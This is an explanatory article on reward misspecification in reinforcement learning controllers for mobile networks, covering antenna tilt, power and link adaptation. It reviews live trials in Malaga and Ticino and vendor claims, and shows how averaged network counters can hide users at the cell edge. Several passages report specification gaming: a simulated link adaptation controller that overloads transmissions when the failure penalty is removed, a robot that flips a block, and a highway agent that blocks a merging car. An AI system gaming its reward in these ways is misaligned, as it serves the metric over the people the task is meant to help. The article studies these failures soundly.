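# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning for radio network control

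## How a radio network is tuned and what a reward can get wrong

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually learns to act in ways that make the reward large. Telecom vendors and university groups have used it to build controllers for mobile networks that set the angle of an antenna, the power of a transmitter, when equipment sleeps, or the order in which phones receive data. They compute the reward from measurements the network already collects. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward ranks some outcomes differently from the way its designers would. A controller can then score well while some users, often those farthest from a mast, get worse service. A few trials have run on live networks, but most of the detailed evidence comes from simulation.

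### Cells, interference and the cell edge

A site is a mast or rooftop with radio equipment on it. It usually carries several antennas facing different ways, each covering a sector, and may transmit on several carriers, which are separate blocks of spectrum. A cell is the area that one sector's antenna serves on one carrier, so a site with three sectors and two carriers has six cells. A phone attaches to a cell whose signal reaches it strongly enough and shares that cell's capacity with the other phones attached to it. Throughput, the data rate a user gets, therefore drops as more phones attach to the cell.

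Engineers describe a phone's radio conditions with two figures. RSRP (reference signal received power) is the received strength of a known signal from the cell. SINR (signal to interference plus noise ratio) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the sum of the power from all other cells on the same carrier and the receiver's own noise. Neighbouring cells commonly use the same carrier, so their signals interfere with each other. The wanted signal dominates close to the mast, but halfway to the next mast the two signals may be equally strong. The data rate then drops sharply, even though RSRP may still be fairly good.

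The cell edge is where a cell's signal is weakest or the interference is strongest. A courtyard behind a tall building can be part of it, even if it is close to the mast. Operators often measure service at the cell edge by the 5th percentile of user throughput, the rate that 95 percent of users exceed.

### What tilting an antenna does

Downtilt is the angle of an antenna's beam below the horizontal. Remote electrical tilt lets an operator change it without sending anyone up the mast. The signal weakens away from the centre of the beam, and *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (Xu, Wang and Liu, 2026), an academic simulation, uses a common approximation for this loss. The loss in decibels is 12 times the square of the ratio between the user's vertical angle from the centre of the beam and the beam's width, up to a cap.

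Suppose an antenna stands 32 metres up and its beam is 10 degrees wide. A phone 900 metres away sits about 2 degrees below the horizontal, and a phone 230 metres away sits about 8 degrees below. If the operator tilts the beam down from 2 degrees to 8, the near phone is now at the centre of the beam and receives about 2.7 times the power. The far phone receives 4.3 decibels less, or 37 percent of the power it had. If the far phone is served by a neighbouring cell, the change helps it, because the lost power was interference. If it is served by the tilted antenna and no neighbouring cell reaches it, the operator may have opened a coverage hole, a place where no cell's signal is strong enough to use.

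Antenna tilt trades coverage against capacity. A flatter beam covers more ground but gives the cell less capacity (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2020), while a steeper beam raises capacity over a smaller area and risks coverage holes. The best tilt helps mainly by cutting interference in sparser networks and mainly by strengthening the wanted signal in denser ones. *Optimal Base Station Antenna Downtilt in Downlink Cellular Networks* (2018) puts the changeover at about 13 base stations per square kilometre.

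Real cities depart from this geometry. Buildings block some paths and reflect others, so identical settings can perform quite differently at two sites, and pointing the beam at a reflecting wall sometimes serves a group of users better than pointing it at them. Engineers also can't tune cells one at a time, because a change that raises SINR in one cell may lower it in a neighboring one. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks* (Bouton, Farooq and colleagues, 2021), a simulation study by the equipment vendor Ericsson, allows each antenna sixteen tilt angles, which gives a network of 27 cells more than 10 to the power of 32 combinations. Operators have traditionally handled this with hand-written rules, and a learned controller has to outperform a baseline of such rules.

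### How often each setting changes

Antenna tilt is adjusted on a timescale of hours to days. *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization* (Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere, 2020) describes a controller that runs every hour or every weekday, using key performance indicators (KPIs) gathered since its last run. A KPI is a figure computed from network counters, such as average throughput per cell.

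Transmit power and sleep mostly change over seconds to hours. The academic survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists sleep decisions at minutes to hours and power control at milliseconds to seconds. Putting cells to sleep saves electricity when traffic is low. Operators do this with capacity cells, which add throughput in busy places, and leave coverage cells on so that every phone has a cell to connect to.

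Scheduling and link adaptation operate on a timescale of about a millisecond. The scheduler assigns slices of spectrum to phones for the next time slot. Many schedulers follow proportional fairness, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of users' throughputs, so taking one user from 1 to 2 megabits per second counts as much as taking another from 10 to 20. Link adaptation then sets how many bits to pack into each transmission. Packing too few wastes capacity, but if there are too many, the phone cannot decode the packet and the base station has to resend it, up to four more times in the 5G standard. The usual rule-based method targets a failure rate, typically 10 percent.

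These speeds also determine where the software runs. In an open radio network, where operators can install control programs from independent suppliers, rApps act over seconds or longer and xApps over roughly 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Scheduling stays inside the radio node because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the scheduler has (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*). Sources differ on which tasks belong to rApps and which to xApps. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) places coverage and capacity optimization in the slower rApp loop, whereas *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* assigns it chiefly to xApps and gives energy saving to both.

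### A tilt controller that learns

The safe-learning study by Vannella and colleagues, a simulation by Ericsson and the Swedish university KTH, is a small example of a complete reinforcement learning problem. The simulated city has 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 phones, and the controller adjusts each cell separately. At every step, the controller receives the state as four numbers between 0 and 1: the current downtilt and KPIs for coverage, capacity and quality, where quality refers to interference between neighbouring cells. It then tilts the antenna down a notch, tilts it up a notch, or leaves it alone. The network responds, the controller receives its reward, and the cycle repeats. The policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities for each action, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward.

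The reward in this case is the logarithm of one plus the squares of the three KPIs. If a high KPI means good service, squaring favours uneven results. With equal quality, for example, coverage of 0.9 and capacity of 0.3 earn a higher reward than 0.6 on both. If a high KPI means poor service and the formula has a minus sign, squaring favours balanced results. The published formula has no minus sign, but the average rewards in the results are all negative, so the group probably used the version that favours balance.

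A discount factor sets how much later rewards count. Vannella and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward counts for a tenth less with each step of delay, and one ten steps later counts about 35 percent as much as an immediate one. Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues set it to zero in another Ericsson simulation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2023), because they do not accept poor service now in return for better service later. This rules out some good plans, such as one in which a cell has to get slightly worse before its neighbours can improve.

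A controller that always repeated its best-known action would never find a better one, so training needs exploration, which means occasionally trying something else, often at random. In a live network, those experiments can worsen service for real callers. Online learning, in which the controller learns from the network it is steering, carries this risk. Offline learning avoids it by using records of what an earlier policy did. The off-policy study by Vannella and colleagues used 309,435 records from live 4G networks under a hand-written tilt rule. The learned policies beat the rule on held-out test records, but none of them controlled a live antenna in that study. The records are also incomplete, because the old rule usually left the tilt unchanged, and they don't show what would have happened if it had moved the tilt in those cases.

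Developers can also train in a digital twin, a simulator or emulator of the network, though its physics will differ somewhat from the real network's. Mendo and colleagues combined the methods. They trained their controller on 500 simulated episodes of 20 steps, changing antenna tilts one degree at a time, and then ran it on a larger simulated network that stood in for the real one. A version that kept learning there did better on average than a frozen copy, but its results peaked at step 14, by which point most antennas had reached good angles, and then declined. The group suspects that the small oscillations that followed produced misleading data, which made the controller forget part of what it had learned.

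### Misspecification, gaming, chosen trade-offs and learning failures

An operator wants good service for its customers at a tolerable cost, but no counter measures this. Designers therefore reward a proxy, commonly a weighted sum of KPIs such as throughput, latency, fairness and energy use. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways a proxy can differ from the true objective. It can give the right quantities the wrong weights, substitute a different quantity for the intended one, or measure the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

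A tilt reward that counts only the cell being tilted has this last fault, because it fully rewards a change that helps that cell but causes heavy interference in the next one. Mendo and colleagues compared such a reward with one that included neighbours. Over 300 simulated episodes, the controller without neighbours raised the share of traffic with both adequate signal and adequate SINR by 27.6 percent, and the controller with neighbours raised it by 31.6 percent. The reward explains only part of this gap, because the first controller also lacked neighbour measurements in its state. Both controllers beat the rule-based baseline, which raised the share by 16.3 percent, so a misspecified reward can still produce a useful controller.

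Pan and colleagues found the same in academic simulations outside radio. Five of the nine rewards they deliberately misspecified led to worse results on the true objective, and the other four did no harm. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a reward is misspecified only when the resulting policy fails the user's expectations, so the four harmless rewards would not count. The wider definition is safer for a radio network because a flaw that is harmless today may cause harm when traffic shifts or a stronger learning algorithm is used.

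Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward's designers intended. In a robotics example from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the designers wanted a red block stacked on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the block. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which worked correctly.

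*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (Demirel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from link adaptation. In this Ericsson simulation, the reward is spectral efficiency, the number of bits delivered per unit of spectrum and time, minus a penalty for each failed transmission. The group deliberately set the penalty to zero to demonstrate its purpose. The controller then sent more bits than the channel could carry in one transmission and relied on retransmissions to deliver them. Spectral efficiency rose to about 40 percent above the rule-based baseline in a test with fast-moving users. But failure rates reached double digits, and throughput, which counts the whole time needed to deliver a packet, was lower than with a moderate penalty. Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated highway when they rewarded average speed instead of commute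 time. Larger neural networks learned to hold a merging car on the ramp indefinitely, which sped up traffic on the main road but made the average commute longer.

The same penalty is also an example of a chosen trade-off, a loss that the designers knew about and accepted when they set the reward. Demirel and colleagues recommend a penalty weight of about 0.5, which gives up some spectral efficiency in exchange for throughput. A designer who raised the weight to 2 would get failure rates in the low single digits but slower service. Nothing has gone wrong from the designer's point of view, though the users who get the slower service may disagree.

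In a learning failure, the controller scores poorly on its own reward. In their safe-learning study, Vannella and colleagues deliberately stopped training one tilt controller early. It averaged a reward of −0.327, better than random tilting (−0.562) but well short of the rule-based baseline (−0.219). Changing the reward would have been the wrong fix, because the controller had not yet learned to score well on the existing one.

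These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. Demirel and colleagues trained one link adaptation controller only on phones that always have data waiting, and close to the mast it packed too few bits into its transmissions because it failed to recognize an excellent channel. The controller with a penalty weight of 2 also packs in too few bits, so a technician watching the counters would see cautious transmissions in both cases. A controller with the same design and reward but more varied training did not have this problem near the mast, whereas no amount of training would remove the caution caused by the heavy penalty. Better training can even make matters worse. A weak learner may never find the loophole in a misspecified reward, as happened with the smaller networks on the simulated highway, so the flaw shows only once the learning failure is fixed.

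## What has been deployed in live networks and what was published

An outsider would need the reward formula, and results for the worst-served users as well as the average, to tell a misspecified reward from a learning failure in a working network. Companies have published very little of either for controllers on live networks. The two best-documented trials date from 2021, when the equipment vendor Ericsson described a tilt controller in Spain and a power controller in Switzerland. Learned controllers have since gone on sale, and operators in several countries have tried them on commercial traffic. Nearly all the public figures come from the companies that sell or use the software.

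### Three grades of evidence

A live-network result comes from equipment serving customers, so it reflects real buildings, phones and traffic. But an operator cannot run the same week with both the old and new settings, so some of any change may come from holidays, weather or growth in traffic. The companies involved also choose which figures to release.

Vendor simulations run on a company's own model of a network. Papers about them often print the reward and compare the controller with a baseline over many runs, as Mendo and colleagues did over 300 episodes, but outsiders cannot rerun the proprietary simulator. Academic simulations come from university groups, which usually disclose the most about their methods. The simulated networks tend to be small or regular in layout, and the baselines are sometimes weak.

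Reported gains can differ greatly between grades. In the academic simulation *Reinforcement Learning-Based Power Optimization in Wireless Networks with Sector-Level Control*, a controller cut power use by up to 50.8 percent against a static baseline. The live trial in Switzerland cut the base stations' electricity use by 3.4 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the simulated controller could switch cells off and the Swiss one only turned transmitters down, but an operator who planned a network around the larger figure would still save less than expected.

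Two studies drew on live networks but count as simulation because their controllers' actions did not reach customers. *Energy-Efficient Antenna Muting in Massive MIMO Networks Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Kouvatseas and Dang, describes a controller that switches off some of an antenna's transmitters to save energy. Its simulation draws on a live network, and one author works at both Ericsson and a French university. The off-policy tilt study by Vannella and colleagues learned from live network records without moving an antenna.

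### Malaga: tilting 127 antennas' beams

MásMóvil, a Spanish operator, wanted less congestion and faster downloads during busy hours in Malaga, where many of its cells had remote electrical tilt. The trial area contained 267 4G cells on several carriers. Ericsson selected 127 of them, all on one carrier in the 1,800 MHz band (Ericsson, 2021). Each frequency band had its own tilt mechanism, so the controller could tilt one cell's beam without tilting the others at the same site.

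Ericsson first trained the controller on a network simulator, where erratic early exploration could do no harm, and then connected it to the live network. There it received performance measurements, changed the antenna tilts in small steps and kept learning from the resulting rewards. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, and no engineer chose or filtered them before they took effect. This is probably the clearest public example of a reinforcement learning controller that both acted on a commercial mobile network and learned from it.

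Each cell's reward also included the effect on its closest neighbours, so Ericsson kept measuring the 140 cells it did not tune.

Busy-hour downlink throughput per user rose by 12 percent, and the congestion rate fell close to zero. Traffic volume stayed similar, which matters because a lighter load would have raised throughput by itself. Ericsson also used the 140 untuned cells as a benchmark but published no figures for them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 12 percent gain came from the new tilts. Even with those figures, the comparison would be imperfect, because changing one cell's antenna tilt shifts traffic and interference in the cells around it.

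Only part of the reward is public. Ericsson's chart of the trial, which covers November and December, plots an "accessibility reward" and a "traffic reward" as percentages. In telecoms, accessibility normally means the share of connection attempts that succeed. Ericsson described the two as contributing to the reward, so there may have been other components, and it gave no definitions or weights. Mendo and colleagues at Ericsson in Malaga later published a complete tilt reward for their simulation, but its components have different names and it may not be the reward used for MásMóvil's antennas.

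### Ticino: less power, then new tilts

Switzerland strictly limits the power that mobile sites may radiate. Swisscom, the largest Swiss operator, wanted room under those limits for a second low-frequency carrier, to be shared by 4G and 5G. It therefore aimed to cut the power of the existing 4G carrier as far as possible while keeping its coverage and quality. The trial ran in the canton of Ticino on a cluster of 163 cells using 4G in the 800 MHz band, and Ericsson selected 100 of them for power changes.

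Ericsson trained the power controller on an emulator, a digital twin that contains a partial replica of the real network, until it had final settings for every cell. Engineers then loaded those settings into the live network. Ericsson said it skipped live iterations because the emulator predicts the effect of a power change very accurately, but it did not publish predicted and measured values side by side. This method avoids the risk of exploring on live customers, but if the emulator overestimated the signal in a mountain valley, for example, the controller had no live reward from which to learn of the error. After the power changes, Ericsson adjusted the antenna tilts with the simulator-based approach.

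Transmit power fell by 10 percent and downlink throughput rose by 12 percent. Lowering power can raise throughput because each cell's signal interferes with its neighbours' signals. The new tilts may also have helped, but Ericsson did not separate the effects of the two steps.

A second round of power and tilt changes tested how far the method could go. Transmit power ended 20 percent below its starting level, but the throughput gain shrank to 5.5 percent. Compared with the end of the first round, Swisscom cut power by another 11 percent and lost about 6 percent of throughput. The operator seems to have chosen this trade-off deliberately, since it needed the headroom, could see the throughput loss, and still had average throughput above its starting level.

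The average is less informative about places with weak signals. A 20 percent power cut is about 1 decibel. Where interference from other cells limits the data rate, cutting every cell by 1 decibel changes little, because the wanted signal and the interference fall together. Deep inside a building or far up a valley, the receiver's own noise is the limit, so SINR falls by almost the full decibel. The 20 percent is also an average over the tuned cells, so some may have lost considerably more. Keeping coverage was a condition of the exercise, but Ericsson published no coverage figures from before or after it.

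The electricity saving was small because much of a base station's equipment draws power regardless of how strongly the station transmits. Ericsson calculated that the 20 percent cut in radiated power lowered the base stations' consumption by 3.4 percent.

### Published and missing measures

The table sets out what Ericsson made public about each trial.

| Measure | MásMóvil, Malaga (live network) | Swisscom, Ticino (live network) |
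|---|---|---|
| Average downlink throughput | Up 12% in busy hours | Up 12% after the first round, 5.5% after the second |
| Congestion | Close to zero at the end; no starting level | No figure |
| Traffic volume | "Similar"; no figure | No figure |
| Transmit power | Not part of the trial | Down 10%, then 20% |
| Base station electricity use | No figure | Down 3.4% |
| Coverage and signal quality | No figure | A stated aim; no figure |
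| Cell-edge or 5th-percentile throughput | No figure | No figure |
| Dropped connections and failed handovers | No figure | No figure |
| Uplink throughput | No figure | No figure |
| Cells outside the tuned group | Ericsson monitored them; no figure | No figure |
| Reward | Two components in a chart; no formula | No formula |

The missing cell-edge figure leaves the most room for doubt. With 95 users at 20 megabits per second each and five at 2, average throughput would still rise by 12 percent if the 95 gained 12.3 percent and the five lost half their throughput. Nothing suggests that this happened in Malaga or Ticino, but the published averages would look the same if it had. Near-zero congestion in Malaga is weak evidence against it, since crowded cells are hard on users with weak signals.

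No fuller account of a live trial seems to have replaced these two. In December 2024, Ericsson's slide deck *Network technology trends*, hosted by the Australian communications regulator, still used the Swisscom trial to illustrate the value of AI in networks, three and a half years after the trial was published.

### Tilt and antenna shaping as products

Ericsson now sells this kind of controller as a pair of rApps. One, the RET Cell Shaper, sets electrical tilt. Ericsson says this rApp uses reinforcement learning and advertises 11 percent more downlink throughput and 7 percent less congestion across a cluster of cells. The figures come from a "highly congested scenario", and a second product page, Ericsson's *Remote Electrical Tilt*, gives them as "up to" 11 and 7 percent. Gains in a typical area should be smaller, because shifting traffic helps most where a congested area has quieter neighbours.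 Neither page makes clear whether the scenario was a live network or a simulation, so the grade of the evidence is unknown.

The other product, the AAS Cell Shaper, works on advanced antennas with beams that software can reshape. It adjusts each cell's horizontal beam width as well as its tilt. Ericsson says this product also uses reinforcement learning, but gives no performance figures.

Both products are listed as "No" under "closed loop", a term that normally means a controller applies its own changes without human approval. This is hard to interpret because the same listings advertise automation of the whole process, from data collection to moving the antenna. Most likely, an engineer approves a batch of proposals before the software carries them out, which would be stricter oversight than in Malaga. The engineer would catch a bizarre tilt, but might miss a hundred reasonable-looking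 ones that together reduce the data rate of some distant users.

According to Ericsson's *rApps for best user experience*, the Cell Shapers improved user throughput and other KPIs in a live network in New York State, and took minutes to produce proposals that would take weeks by hand. Ericsson did not name the operator or say how large the improvement was. In February 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described cell shaping as part of a package of Ericsson rApps that operators can rent. The advertised results include 43 percent more downlink throughput "in cells with issues" and a 4 percent gain in spectral efficiency. The package also finds faults and diagnoses their causes, so these figures don't show how much cell shaping contributed.

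It is unclear whether the Malaga controller stayed in use after its five weeks. MásMóvil has since merged with Orange's Spanish business to form MasOrange. Ericsson (2025) announced in December that MasOrange had installed Ericsson's automation platform with two rApps, one for detecting faulty cells and one for saving energy. Neither sets tilt, but the announcement covers a single project, and MasOrange may run tilt software elsewhere.

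### Link adaptation on commercial traffic

Most of the recent live trials involve a different product, Ericsson's AI-native Scheduler for Link Adaptation, which predicts radio conditions and replaces the usual rule-based method. Bell Canada was the first operator to test it in the field. Fierce Network's *Bell Canada tests Ericsson's AI-native link adaptation tech* reported gains on Bell's live network of up to 20 percent in downlink throughput and 10 percent in spectral efficiency. The trade site Telecompetitor noted in *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* that the press release contained no details of the tests.

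AT&T, Ericsson and the chip maker Intel then ran the software on general-purpose processors and again reported up to 20 percent more throughput, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T and Ericsson boost Cloud RAN performance with AI-native software*. The test used AT&T's licensed spectrum, but it was a proof of concept, and the companies did not say it carried customers' traffic.

T-Mobile in the United States went further and ran large-scale trials on live traffic. In May 2026, RF Globalnet (2026) reported that T-Mobile and Ericsson had announced a spectral efficiency gain of close to 10 percent and up to 15 percent more downlink throughput than with rule-based methods. The results matched those of earlier, smaller trials, so they are less likely to be due to a lucky choice of test area. TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation* reports that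 the companies also promised reliable performance in poor radio conditions, but they gave no separate figure for users in those conditions.

A European trial followed within months, when Orange Spain tested the software on its live 5G network in Madrid in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*. By early December, ADSLZone's *Orange empieza a usar IA en su red móvil 5G+* (2026) had reported that speeds could rise by more than 20 percent.

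The French operator Bouygues Telecom has released the most informative numbers. In its trial on a commercial 3.5 GHz 5G network around Paris, downlink throughput rose by 13 percent on average and by as much as 21 percent in some areas, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Bouygues Telecom et Ericsson dopent les débits 5G grâce à l'IA* (2026). Spectral efficiency rose by up to 19.5 percent at some sites. Throughput must have risen by less than 13 percent in other areas, but the companies have not said how much less, or whether it fell anywhere. Bouygues plans to deploy the software nationwide in 2027.

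None of these announcements establishes that the software uses reinforcement learning. The T-Mobile release describes a neural network that predicts radio conditions, and Le Monde Informatique mentions models trained on data from commercial traffic. IEEE ComSoc's account of the AT&T test calls the software a "learning algorithm" and describes the technique as typically a lightweight neural network or time-series model trained on past channel data. All three descriptions fit supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers from past data, but they do not rule out reinforcement learning, which can also use neural networks and learn from records.

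Ericsson's researchers do have a reinforcement learning version of link adaptation. Soldati, Tatino and colleagues (2026) use it as a numerical example in *When AI has no time to think*, but do not connect it to the commercial product. On common 5G frequencies, link adaptation has roughly 10 to 30 microseconds to finish, and their full-sized neural network of about 115,000 parameters was too slow. They trained smaller neural networks to imitate it, and the smallest, with about 3,500 parameters, came close to matching its throughput. A neural network of that size trained without imitation lost 10 to 25 percent. If a neural network learns online in a live radio network, every version that acts during training must also meet the deadline.

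The type of learning affects what these trials can show about rewards. Training a supervised predictor penalizes forecast errors in either direction, and a separate rule can then use the forecast to choose a transmission. A reinforcement learning controller learns whichever choices earn the most reward, even if that means overloading the channel, as in the simulation by Demirel and colleagues. The live trials are good evidence that learned software can raise average throughput for real customers, but until Ericsson discloses the method, they are not evidence about how reward-driven controllers behave.

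### Other vendors and other settings

Ericsson put its learned radio software on general sale on 11 June 2026, as a subscription that runs on existing equipment. By then it had counted more than 15 deployments and trials, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's June 2026 Mobility Report Highlights + AI impact on network traffic* (2026). The Australian operator Optus uses the software and has reported gains in link adaptation on its live network. Blackman (2026) reports in *AI-RAN gets real* that SK Telecom in South Korea cautioned that such features are still hard to extend across networks with equipment from several vendors.

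O2 Telefónica's *Open RAN in the mobile network* (2022) announced that a Nokia controller would independently optimize a cluster of cells in Berlin's Hellersdorf district over the following months. The company called the method artificial intelligence without saying which kind. Nokia's *MantaRay RIC* reports successful limited trials of several xApps on AT&T's commercial 5G network, also without naming the type of learning. Nokia has trained a scheduler with reinforcement learning and compared it with proportional fairness, but the results in its white paper come from its own simulation.

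Orange has been openly cautious about moving from simulation to live networks. Nokia predicts that AI in its base stations can double spectral efficiency by 2028. Orange accepts the premise but first wants to see consistent gains in a live network, according to *Nokia's 2x spectral efficiency bet meets Orange reality* (de Looper, 2026). In September 2026, Orange was preparing such a test, according to *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026).

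The largest percentage gains reported from live networks are in energy saving. Ericsson and Vodafone UK cut the daily power use of 5G radio units by up to 33 percent at trial sites in London (Ericsson, 2025). They credited AI and machine learning, without specifying the type of learning, and said users noticed no effect. The Norwegian operator Telenor and Ericsson trained software agents in simulation and projected a 4 percent energy saving for radio units, according to Telecoms Tech News (2025). The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a maximum from selected trial sites and the second is a projection.

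The platforms that run such controllers are spreading faster than detailed results are being published. Ericsson's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network* reports that AT&T let an outside developer's rApp change settings on its production network in 2025, again with no mention of reinforcement learning. In RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026), the market researcher SNS Telecom & Research forecasts that spending on rApp and xApp platforms and their applications will grow by 40 percent a year through 2030, as operators replace older automation tools.

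### No public incidents, and some reasons for silence

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an incident, a rollback or an operator's complaint involving a learned radio controller on a live network. Good engineering may be part of the reason, since the Malaga controller moved tilts in small steps after training in a simulator, and the commercial tilt products may leave the final decision to an engineer. Another reason is the small number of confirmed cases. Malaga, Ticino and the unnamed network in New York State are the only live networks described here for which the vendor has confirmed reinforcement learning.

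Companies also have reasons to withhold results. A vendor gains nothing by publicizing a failed trial, and an operator is reluctant to tell competitors where its coverage is poor. Contracts between vendors and operators commonly treat performance data as confidential, and the contracts are rarely public. Even success stories can omit the customer's name, as Nokia's *North American operator takes autonomous RAN optimization to the next level* does, and as Ericsson does with its customer in New York.

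Minor harm would also be hard to recognize. Outage-reporting rules generally cover large losses of service, not slower connections at the edge of a few cells. Affected customers cannot tell that an antenna moved. Engineers routinely try a setting and undo it, so a rollback might be recorded only in a change log.

All the live results above are favourable, but publication bias would produce that pattern even if some trials had gone badly. Bell Canada, T-Mobile, Orange Spain, Optus and Bouygues have publicly endorsed claims of gains from Ericsson's link adaptation. Other customers may still be testing, prefer confidentiality or have found too little to announce.

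Figures that begin with "up to" add a second selection effect because they report only the best result. If a controller with no effect were tested in ten areas where measured throughput varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the best of the ten would, on average, show a gain of nearly 8 percent. An average over all the areas, such as Bouygues' 13 percent, is much less affected.

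Academic journals also favour controllers that beat their baselines, but researchers can break a controller on purpose in simulation, as Demirel and colleagues did, and publish what went wrong. An operator that did this on a live network would be experimenting on paying customers.

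## How network measurements become a reward, and whom they leave out

Companies report averages from their trials partly because network equipment records averages by default. The reward for a learned controller is usually built from the same records. Engineers and their software sum or average the data several times to reduce measurements from individual phones to a single number. Each step loses some information, and information about people with weak service is the easiest to lose.

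### From a phone to a cell counter

A connected phone measures RSRP from its own cell and neighbouring cells and reports the results to the base station. The base station also records how much data it has sent to that phone and how long this took. At this stage the network still has a separate record for each connection, though often without the phone's exact location.

The base station then combines these records into counters for the whole cell. *TS 128 552* (2025) defines the counters for 5G. It was written by 3GPP, the international group that sets mobile network standards, and republished by ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. To calculate average downlink throughput per user, the base station divides all the data it delivered in the cell by the total time the downloads took. People who spend longer downloading therefore count for more than they would in a simple average of users'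 data rates.

Suppose nine people download at 20 megabits per second (Mbps) and a tenth person at 2. If all ten download for the same length of time, the counter shows 18.2 Mbps, the ordinary average. If each downloads a 100-megabit file, the tenth person needs 50 seconds while the others need 5, and the counter shows 10.5 Mbps. The counter can therefore change when what people download changes, even if radio conditions stay the same.

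Under the standard, this average excludes any burst of data that fits in one time slot, such as a short message. A message may be excluded near the mast, where it fits in one slot, but counted at the cell edge, where it needs several. The base station also takes a throughput sample only when it has emptied the queue of data waiting for a phone. Read literally, this excludes a download that breaks off because the connection fails. If there is nothing to measure during the period, the standard sets the average to zero, so a cell that carried only short messages shows the same figure as a cell that delivered nothing.

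The standard also defines a histogram, for which the base station counts the throughput samples in each range. 3GPP's *A.9 Monitoring of UE Throughput in NG-RAN* suggests using it to monitor the spread of throughput within a cell and estimate the share of satisfied users. The histogram preserves much of the information that the average loses, but ETSI leaves the number and width of the ranges to the equipment manufacturer. If the lowest range runs from 0 to 5 Mbps, a user's throughput can fall from 2 Mbps to 0.5 Mbps without changing the histogram.

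### From a quarter of an hour to one number

Counters accumulate over a fixed period, typically 15 minutes or an hour, which hides short failures. A cell that is full for six minutes and 40 percent loaded for the rest of the hour has an average load of 46 percent, which looks comfortable. The 5G standard includes a histogram of load because averages can hide overloads as brief as a millisecond.

Averaging over time also mixes the effects of different actions. If a controller changes transmit power every minute, a 15-minute average covers fifteen settings and can obscure one bad setting among fourteen good ones. Changing antenna tilt only once a day avoids this problem, but the crowd of users may also change from one day to the next, and the reward can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the tilt.

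Designers then combine the measurements from different cells. In their tilt simulation at Ericsson, Bouton and colleagues summed the logarithm of each cell's average user throughput. The logarithm discourages the controller from improving a strong cell at the expense of a weak one. Within a cell, however, moving 1 Mbps from the weakest user to the strongest leaves the reward unchanged. Each cell also counts equally, whether it serves 5 people or 500. The controller's state includes the 10th percentile of SINR in each cell, which provides some information about weak users, but the reward gives the controller no particular incentive to help them.

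The last step is usually the weighted sum of KPIs, in which a gain in one KPI can pay for a loss in another.

### Five summaries of the same ten users

In the earlier example, nine users in a cell each get 20 Mbps and one, at the cell edge, gets 2. After a controller changes the antenna's tilt, the nine get 23 Mbps each and the tenth gets 0.5. In a worse version, the tenth user loses service completely and is no longer counted. The table shows how five common summaries change in each case. Here n is the number of users counted, x₁ to xₙ are their throughputs, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last row uses a threshold of 5 Mbps and assumes that everyone downloads for the same length of time.

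| Summary | Formula | Before | Tenth user at 0.5 Mbps | Tenth user not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | 18.2 Mbps | 20.75 (up 14%) | 23 (up 26%) |
| Sum of logarithms, in Mbps | ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ | 27.65 | 27.53 | 28.22 |
| Sum of logarithms, in kbps | Same | 96.73 | 96.60 | 90.39 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 15.9 Mbps | 15.7 (down 1.3%) | 23 (up 45%) |
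| 5th percentile | Throughput of the user ranked 0.05n from the bottom, rounded up | 2 Mbps | 0.5 (down 75%) | 23 (11.5 times as high) |
| Share of traffic above a threshold | Traffic of users at or above 5 Mbps / all traffic | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

The arithmetic mean rises by 14 percent because the nine users gain 27 Mbps between them and the tenth loses 1.5.

Logarithms measure proportional changes instead. The geometric mean is the average of the logarithms converted back into Mbps, so it rises and falls with their sum as long as the number of users stays the same. Both fall only slightly in the example, because nine gains of 15 percent nearly offset one loss of 75 percent. If the nine users had gained 17 percent, both would have risen. A proportionally fair reward heavily penalizes sacrificing a weak user, but a controller can still increase its reward by doing so if the other users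 gain enough.

The 5th percentile falls by the full 75 percent because, in a group of ten, it is the slowest user's throughput. In a cell with 1,000 users, it is the 50th slowest user's throughput, and the 49 slower users could drop to almost nothing without changing it.

The 5th percentile is also hard to learn from. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Oriented User Scheduling for Bursty Downlink Transmission Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considered rewarding a simulated scheduler for each change in the 5th percentile from one time slot to the next. The change was almost always zero. The percentile dropped sharply when a new user arrived with nothing yet delivered and jumped when the base station first served that user, so this reward would mostly track user arrivals.

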